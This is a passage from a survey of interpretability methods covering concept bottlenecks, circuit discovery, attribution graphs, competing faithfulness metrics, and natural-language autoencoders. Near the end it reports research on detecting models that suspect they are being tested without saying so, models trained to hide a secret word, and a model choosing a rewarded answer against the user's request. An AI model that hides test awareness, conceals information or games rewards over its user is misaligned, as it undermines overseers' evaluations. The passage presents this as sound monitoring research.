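Writing a list of concepts for a language model is much harder than writing one for knee X-rays, because the model must handle almost any subject. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert-chosen concepts do not transfer easily between tasks, or sometimes even between datasets. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a bottleneck may discard information the task needs. *From Found to Designed* (2026) nevertheless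 argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, like attention, instead of looking for them after training.

Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, their language model that fills in masked words. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used an automatic labeller to mark the concepts in over a trillion tokens of text. The model's score for each possible word is an exact sum that includes a contribution from each concept, and users can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller versions, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale, and the named concepts accounted for more of each prediction in larger models.

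These results weaken the old assumption that building in concepts must make a model much less capable. But an exact sum does not rule out leakage. In the one-concept version of the toy network, "negated" accounts for the whole output, yet the name is still misleading. A list of 33,000 concepts is also about a thousand times longer than most people in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study wanted, so users will depend on another method to choose the few they see.

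## Circuits: recovering the algorithm a network runs

Circuit researchers treat a trained network as an undocumented program. They consider it explained once they can say which parts compute what and correctly predict how changing those parts will affect the network.

The best argument for this standard is that it makes an explanation easy to refute. A probe can succeed on a unit that the network ignores, and a bottleneck can carry information that its concept names don't describe. But anyone who claims that h2 makes "not good" negative in the toy sentiment network also predicts that the negative score will disappear without h2. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that neural networks suit such experiments unusually well, because researchers can read and set every number in them. Researchers who study economies or brains can observe only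 some of the variables and control even fewer.

This kind of explanation, if correct, should also let researchers predict how the network will respond to an untried input or to removing one of its parts, which they can't do from a list of past outputs alone.

### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output, most simply with zero. But later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual level of activity, so a zero can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the information removed. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies within the set. If every text in the set calls for a name, for example, the average can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name.

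Activation patching instead takes the replacement from one particular input. Researchers usually choose two inputs that differ in one respect, record a component's activation on one, and insert it while the network processes the other. In the toy network, h2 is 1 for "not good" and 0 for "good". Patching the 1 into "good" changes the output from 1 to 1 − 1 = 0, so h2 carries part of the difference between the two texts.

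Path patching is a more selective version that changes what one component sends to a chosen receiver and leaves its other connections unchanged. The selectivity matters in a transformer because many later components read each head's output.

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. In the toy network, replacing h3 with any value leaves all four outputs unchanged. Setting h2 to zero changes the score of "not good" from −1 to 0, and setting h1 to zero changes the score of "good" from 1 to 0. The circuit for this network is therefore h1, h2 and their connections.

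### The heads that find "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They examined how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

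A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names so far, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out. They sorted these heads into seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and records where |
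| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses that information to locate the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers stop working |

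They found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they used path patching to replace its direct contribution to the output with the one it made on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on towards the input.

They also tested what many of the heads do. If a name mover copies whatever it attends to, giving it any name should raise that name's score. For all three name movers, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

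The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and the name itself matters less, which would have been hard to guess from the algorithm. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with values from sentences where this position was different. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Values from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

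The team was also surprised to find backup heads. When it disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads started copying the name. The team suggested that the model may have learned this from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The result shows that a part can do important work even if removing it changes little.

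### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then checked the whole circuit against three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, F(C) is the same average for the circuit C with the rest of the model ablated, and ∖ means "without".

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two still perform alike after losing the same parts, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's components.
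- Minimality: every component v matters once some set K of the others is gone, so |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for some K.

Completeness is needed because a faithful circuit can leave out redundant mechanisms. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough to perform the task. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if researchers delete that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works using the other copy.

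The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. On minimality, every head could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so no head is irrelevant, though some contribute very little.

The circuit did worse on completeness. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both the circuit and the model, the two still behaved similarly. But a head-by-head search for damaging sets found some whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between them, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets were odd mixtures of heads from several classes, and the team could not say why they mattered. Measuring faithfulness did not reveal this problem, as a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one.

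The 87% also depends partly on components that the explanation does not cover. The team left the layers between the attention layers intact in all the main experiments. The model could not do the task with all but the first of them disabled, and the paper does not explain what these layers contribute.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating repeated names, repeating the correct name, "Mary", as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. Even so, a list of important words would not have led to this experiment as directly.

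The toy circuit passes all three tests perfectly. Removing h1 or h2 changes one of the outputs by 1, and since h3 has no effect, the circuit and the full network always give the same outputs when the same units are removed from both.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

After identifying a circuit's parts, researchers still need to test whether those parts carry out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues provided a test based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a more detailed one. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. They then pair each variable with a location in the network, make corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs still agree.

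The changes are called interchange interventions, and in the network they are a form of patching. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm's output is 6. Replacing its intermediate sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), which is 9, changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers then copy the activations at the chosen location from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). If the network also outputs 12, and it matches the algorithm for every other pair of inputs, the location plays the role of x + y.

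Geiger and colleagues applied this method to models that decide whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT was right 88% of the time, and an older type of network was right 46% of the time. For almost every intermediate step they tested, the researchers found a substantial group of examples on which BERT matched a logical algorithm for the task, but the groups were much smaller for the older network. They could use probes to read one intermediate result from nearly every location they tried in BERT, but the interventions showed that the model used it at only a few.

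Perfect agreement is rare in trained networks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define this measure in *Causal Abstraction* and show that activation patching, ablation and circuit analysis all fit the same theory. They describe the goal as finding "faithful simplifications" of a network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that an approximate match is the realistic aim for large models.

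### A rule that fits every output of the toy network

The toy network's scores fit a neat rule:

s = p(1 − 2n)

The rule is that "good" is worth 1, and the sign flips if the text contains "not". It gives the correct output for all four texts, and many people would accept it as an explanation.

As an algorithm, the rule computes a sign from n and then multiplies it by p. The network does not store this sign in h3, although h3 is the obvious place for it because it copies n. If h3 held the sign, patching its value from "not good" into "good" would change the output to −1, but the output stays at 1.

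A careless summary of these tests could hide the failure. There are 16 ways to choose one text to run and one to patch from, and the rule's prediction matches the network's output in 12 of them, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%. But in those 12 cases the rule predicts that the patch will change nothing, which is trivially true of a unit that doesn't affect the output. In the other four, the rule predicts a change that doesn't happen. Geiger, Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by concentrating on interventions that change the algorithm's output.

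The sign isn't stored in h1 and h2 either. Both are 0 for "not" and for the text with neither word, although the rule gives those texts opposite signs. So nothing the output depends on could store the sign.

A clumsier algorithm does match the network. It has one detector for "good" without "not" and another for the two words together, and it subtracts the second from the first. If h1 is paired with the first detector and h2 with the second, the algorithm and the network agree on every interchange intervention. There is a separate dispute about whether such experiments always narrow the candidates to one algorithm. Here they rule out the sign-flipping rule as an account of how the network works, which no test of the network's ordinary outputs could do. Someone who only wants to predict the scores can still use that rule, but it doesn't help an engineer predict what will happen without h2.

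### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Sorting heads by hand took a lot of work even in GPT-2 small, and the single units of a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the second problem in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) by studying a more readable substitute for the model. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers of units between the attention layers. The transcoder does this with features in the circuit researchers' sense, only a small fraction of which are active at a time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time, had 30 million features.

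When the team replaced the original layers of a smaller test model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of prompts, although the team had left out the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder and the original layers, and they fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but this is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

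The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are mainly active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activation of the sending feature multiplied by a weight, and the strengths of all connections into a feature add up to its total input. The team then removes the least influential nodes and groups similar features by hand.

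In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin", but it could have memorised the connection between the two cities. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses the "Texas" features.

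They tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital produced words that were not capitals. Finally, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

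Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, but they point out that it still depends on the substitute. The "Texas" and "California" features belong to the transcoder, and only the answer comes from Haiku. If the substitute misdescribed the model, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear, so the swap is good evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to choose the capital, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the graph is right.

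More systematic checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for later ones. The substitute may also leave out steps that the real model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy model with a known multi-step algorithm, which the transcoder rewrote as a sum of single steps. An error of this kind would hide an intermediate step like Texas rather than invent one, but it might make a shortcut look more important than it is.

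Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs also do not show why the model attends to particular words. After a passage about visiting "Aunt Sally", for example, the model reads "Aunt" again and predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which the earlier work on induction heads had explained. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and wrote that even these successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

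### Scores that depend on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had tested their circuits with the same procedure. The studies differed in what they counted as a component, whether they ablated components or connections, what values they substituted, and at which words they substituted them. Four kept the original input and disabled everything outside the circuit. The other three started from a corrupted input and patched in the circuit's activations from the original input to try to restore the answer.

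The team then retested the indirect-object circuit. Scores were lower when they replaced components with their values on another sentence instead of with averages, and when they ablated at every word instead of only the relevant ones. Ablating connections instead of whole heads pushed the typical score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. That result is awkward because this version most directly tests the claim by Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit in terms of connections between heads at particular words. The average also hid large differences between sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

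The toy network shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose someone claims that h2 alone produces the score of −1 for "not good". To test this, they keep h2 and ablate h1:

| Replacement for h1 | Output for "not good" | Share of the −1 recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 100% |
| Its average over the four texts (0.25) | −0.75 | 75% |
| Its value for "good" (1) | 0 | 0% |

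The three tests measure different things. Zero ablation keeps h1 inactive, as it normally is for "not good", so h2 only has to supply the −1. When h1 is instead given its value from "good", the circuit must also account for how "not" turns h1 off, and h2 has no part in that.

Miller and colleagues made the same point with tiny transformers built directly from known programs. In one, a connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the value from another input therefore changes nothing, while zero ablation destroys the information. An earlier study had included this connection in its answer key but searched for circuits by swapping, so all three of its search methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the key and the search, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.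 They concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task".

This also gives circuit researchers a partial reply, since they can choose the ablation to fit the claim. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the indirect-object circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name is needed, and mean ablation if it should only choose between names. But the claim about the circuit does not determine whether to calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, or to average first. They found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores.

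Settings affect which circuit a search finds, as well as how circuits score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a search in a Llama model for the circuit that compares numbers. When the search replaced activations and combined results across examples differently, it found a circuit that barely overlapped with the reference circuit (0.086, where 1 means identical).

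### Circuit methods in 2026

Many researchers now report several tests instead of a single faithfulness score. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure called "kill", which compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing all the components under study. A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on kill if other parts of the model can replace it.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) shows why researchers need to test a circuit both by keeping only its heads and by removing them. In one Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads and setting the rest to zero sometimes preserved performance better than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet removing the comparison heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the comparison set's high score may reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that had been interfering.

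Another check is to compare circuits with random baselines. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This shows that the search methods find something real, but it is weak evidence that a circuit explains the model. Some papers also repeat their experiments with a different ablation. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds mean ablation to its original tests with zero ablation.

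Researchers have also applied these methods well beyond GPT-2. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a set of tools for finding, testing and using circuits in models with billions of parameters. It also helps users turn their own data into the matched pairs of prompts these methods need, work that had kept most research on a few standard tasks. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts circuit tracing to models that generate images, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that process images and text together.

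Explanations of larger models have not been more complete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, discusses a study in which the interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of just 0.21, meaning they recovered about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, so the part that could be read depended on a remainder that nobody had interpreted.

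Researchers also have trouble using circuits to predict a model's behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing the same prompts can lead to a substantially different circuit. It argues that finding a complete circuit for a task is probably impossible, since nobody can test every phrasing, and that researchers who change a model's behaviour through such a circuit can't reliably predict the effect on phrasings they haven't tried. If that is right, many circuits do not yet meet the standard that circuit researchers set for themselves.

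## What "faithful" means to each community

Wang and colleagues found that their circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, and they called this measure faithfulness. Researchers who highlight words in a text and those who build readable substitutes for a model also publish faithfulness scores. Most of them would agree that a faithful explanation matches how the model reached its output. But they test this with different experiments, so nobody can usefully compare their scores.

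### The tests that share the name

Some saliency researchers remove the inputs that a method ranks highest, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for models that highlight parts of a text, tests the model's reliance on the highlighted passage more directly. It uses two measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

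sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

Here f is the model's confidence in its prediction, x is the whole text and r is the highlighted passage. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, a faithful passage should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the passage is nearly enough by itself.)

The two measures can favour different passages. For "not good" in the toy sentiment network, we can treat −s as the confidence that the text is negative:

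| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 2 |
| "not" | 2 | 1 |
| both words | 1 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness favours highlighting "not", because deleting it leaves a positive text. Sufficiency favours highlighting both words, because neither is negative without the other. Papers can also use the same name for different measurements. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021), for example, calculates sufficiency as a difference in accuracy after retraining the model on the highlighted text alone.

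Circuit researchers test faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the circuit's performance with the full model's. Researchers who build a substitute, such as a cross-layer transcoder, check whether its outputs match the original's. Šekrst and Geld object that the second test treats any two mechanisms as equally faithful if their outputs agree.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement between outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They also ask for "explanatory faithfulness", which is the extent to which the intermediate values in an explanation match the model's activations, layer by layer, over some set of data.

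This definition is stricter, but it can be read in two ways. If an explanation must reproduce every activation, even the correct account of the toy network in terms of h1 and h2 fails, because it omits the unused h3. If only the values in the explanation must match activations in the network, the sign-flipping rule s = p(1 − 2n) can pass, because its sign, 1 − 2n, always equals 1 − 2h3. Patching h3 shows that the output doesn't depend on that unit, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require mechanistic explanations to be causal, which would rule out this match.

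Madsen and colleagues, who built the language model Steerling-8B, define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: for every intervention in the set, the change in output that the scores predict is within ξ of the change that occurs.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations that the interventions produce.

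The toy network meets the second condition for deleted words, because a missing word is a normal input for it. To check the first, we can use the scores for "not good" to predict the effect of each deletion, adding the two scores when both words go:

| Deleted | Actual change in s | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| "not" | +2 | +2 | +1 |
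| both words | +1 | +3 | +1 |

If the set of interventions contains only single deletions, the occlusion scores are faithful with a tolerance of 0 and the Shapley values need a tolerance of 1. If it also contains the double deletion, the Shapley values still need only 1, but the occlusion scores need 2. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on which interventions are in the set.

Madsen and colleagues call this kind of accuracy causal faithfulness and distinguish it from semantic faithfulness, which includes whether a concept's name accurately describes what its value encodes. A "sports" concept whose value carries information about gender could be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. Their definition suits their design, since a model that adds up contributions from concepts meets the agreement condition exactly by construction. Still, it is the only one of these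 definitions that requires researchers to state which changes they mean and how much error they will accept.

| Test | What researchers measure | How an explanation can pass it and fail another |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | Accuracy that a new network loses without the highlighted inputs | Pixels can pass because they hold unique information, even if the original network ignored them |
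| Comprehensiveness | Confidence lost without the highlighted text | "Not" does best on "not good", but it is not sufficient for a negative score |
| Sufficiency | Confidence lost with only the highlighted text | A passage can be enough by itself but have low comprehensiveness because the rest of the text repeats the evidence |
| Circuit's share of behaviour | Performance with everything else ablated | With h1 at zero, h2 alone recovers the full −1, but this account wrongly implies that patching h1 would change nothing |
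| Substitute's match | Agreement between the outputs of the substitute and the original | A list of the four texts and their scores matches the toy network perfectly but has no intermediate steps |
| Explanatory faithfulness | Agreement between the explanation's intermediate values and the activations | On the looser reading, the sign-flipping rule passes, but patching h3 refutes it |
| Stated interventions and tolerance | Gap between predicted and actual effects | Occlusion scores pass for single deletions without describing any step inside the network |

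### "Feature" and "causal"

Other shared words, such as "feature", also mean different things to different communities. To a saliency researcher, removing the feature "not" from "not good" means deleting the word, which raises the toy network's score from −1 to 1. To a circuit researcher, it could mean setting h3, the unit that represents "not", to zero, which leaves the score at −1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features in this second sense as unseen entities that researchers must "posit and discover like subatomic particles".

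The meaning of "causal" also varies. As Madsen and colleagues define it, causal faithfulness requires correct predictions about interventions, such as deleting an input word. The explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "causal-mechanistic" must also describe what happens inside the model. The "causal attention mask" in Steerling-8B only limits how much the model can use later text when it processes earlier text.

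### What the attention debate was about

Jain and Wallace expected attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction to agree with other measures of a word's importance. They also expected very different weights to lead to a different prediction.

The first test compared the weights with gradients. In recurrent networks, where each word's representation also depends on the words around it, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. In a simpler network that represented each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing.

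They disagreed about the second test, in which Jain and Wallace searched for very different weights for each text. The prediction could change by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In a model with two classes, the prediction depends on a single weighted average:

a = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₜcₜ

Each α is an attention weight, each c is a number the model computes at the same position, and t is the number of tokens. One set of film reviews averaged 179 tokens. For a review of that length, keeping the total weight at 1 and *a* unchanged imposes two constraints, which leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore not surprised that the search succeeded.

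Recurrent networks complicate the result further, because the number computed at "was" may already contain information about "waste". A model that attends to "was" may therefore still be using "waste". This weakens the argument that the two words can't both be responsible. But it supports the broader warning from Jain and Wallace, who suspected this mixing themselves, since a weight on a position is then not a score for the word in that position.

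Wiegreffe and Pinter used a stricter method, training a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, the two models' predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, while their attention weights differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. On most datasets, however, this method could not change the weights as much as the text-by-text search had, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called that search's results "a considerable exaggeration".

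They also checked whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight hardly lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varied between them. For one class in a medical dataset it varied greatly, so finding very different weights there means little.

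Their last test asked whether the original weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that looked at each word in isolation and combined the words using a fixed set of weights. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those of the model trained to attend differently. The original weights clearly carry information about which words matter for the task, but the fact that they help another network does not show how the original model used them.

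The factual disagreement was therefore about how freely a trained model's attention can change. On these classification tasks it can change considerably, but less than the first experiment suggested. Later work suggests that this depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a second model failed to produce different weights for question answering or for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

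The rest of the disagreement was a verbal one about whether an explanation has to be the one true account. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that it does when explaining a prediction means stating how responsible each word was, which is how Jain and Wallace used the term. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They thought a model should then highlight all of them, but acknowledged that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. No experiment on attention could settle which definition to use. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that unless researchers know the plausible explanations for a dataset, they can't tell whether very different attention weights are misleading or just another good explanation.

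### Scoring a text by rebuilding the activation

A similar dispute began in 2026 over explanations written in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

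FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

Without preparatory training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the team had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read many texts and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both copies on these descriptions gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The team then trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations from them. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. The finished systems for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

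The toy network shows how little information such a score can require. Suppose the verbalizer writes only whether the text contains "not". The best reconstruction of (h1, h2, h3) is (0, 0.5, 1) when the word is present and (0.5, 0, 0) when it is absent. The average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.625 for always guessing the average activations, so the FVE is 1 − 0.25/0.625 = 0.6. Yet if the network continued from the reconstructed activations, all four outputs would be wrong by 0.5.

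Training doesn't reward true or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. The team found little evidence of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

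For this reason, the team checked its main findings in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between those activations to the model's own. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time and some completions were garbled.

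In another experiment, a prompt showed that even numbers would be rewarded, although the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, which produced more odd answers than a random change did. Compared with the rhyme experiment, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit did not mention odd numbers or any particular answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

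An early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

### Picking out a state without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description in which the first clause links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the score will be the same whether the second clause is true, false or missing.

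Suppose a verbalizer describes the toy network's activations for "not good" in two ways:

- "The text is 'not good', and h2 makes the score negative."
- "The text is 'not good', and h3 makes the score negative."

A reconstructor that learned to use the first half of each sentence will rebuild (0, 1, 1) perfectly from both, but only the first sentence is true. Setting h3 to zero doesn't change the output, which refutes the second.

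Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly tested whether reconstruction favours the truth by deleting individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is what one would expect if the reconstructor rewards claims for being close to the right topic rather than for being true. The deleted claims were also all about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it.

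The objection is correct about the score, but it is weaker against the rhyme and reward experiments, in which researchers changed the model and observed its behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection between the state and the model's choice. They deny that the reward experiment shows that the state is a "belief" about what will be rewarded, since a representation of the instructions could have produced the same result.

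Both sides make substantial concessions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in training explicitly rewards faithfulness, that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbalizer might infer things the activation does not contain. They advise looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente's team never treated a good reconstruction as proof. They worry more about readers of the public announcement, in which Anthropic promised to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", and about uses where no other check exists.

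One such use is detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and marked the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they marked more than 5% of the responses as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was low in ordinary use. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

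These results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference they respond to could be the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, and none of these experiments rules that out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise against reading the percentages as the strength of a belief and recommend using them only for comparisons.

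Later evidence mostly concerns what information the descriptions reveal. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference between each altered model's activations and the original's revealed the word in most cases. This result is impressive because the researchers could check it against a known answer, but naming a secret word does not explain how the model uses it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. That method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

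In this work, "faithful" also has another meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies the word to single claims in a description. To test whether a claim is grounded, the paper reverses it and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It explicitly excludes the question of whether the description matches the model's later computation, which is what Šekrst and Geld mean by faithfulness.

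## Whether experiments inside a model single out one explanation

The most convincing evidence in the dispute over written descriptions came from experiments in which researchers changed the model's activations and observed the output. Circuit researchers generally hold that such interventions settle questions that correlation can't, such as whether the toy sentiment network uses the information a probe can read from h3. Critics agree that interventions eliminate some explanations, but argue that many others usually remain, so passing every test doesn't show that an explanation is the right one. They call such an explanation not identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single it out from the alternatives.

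### Editing a fact where the model does not seem to store it

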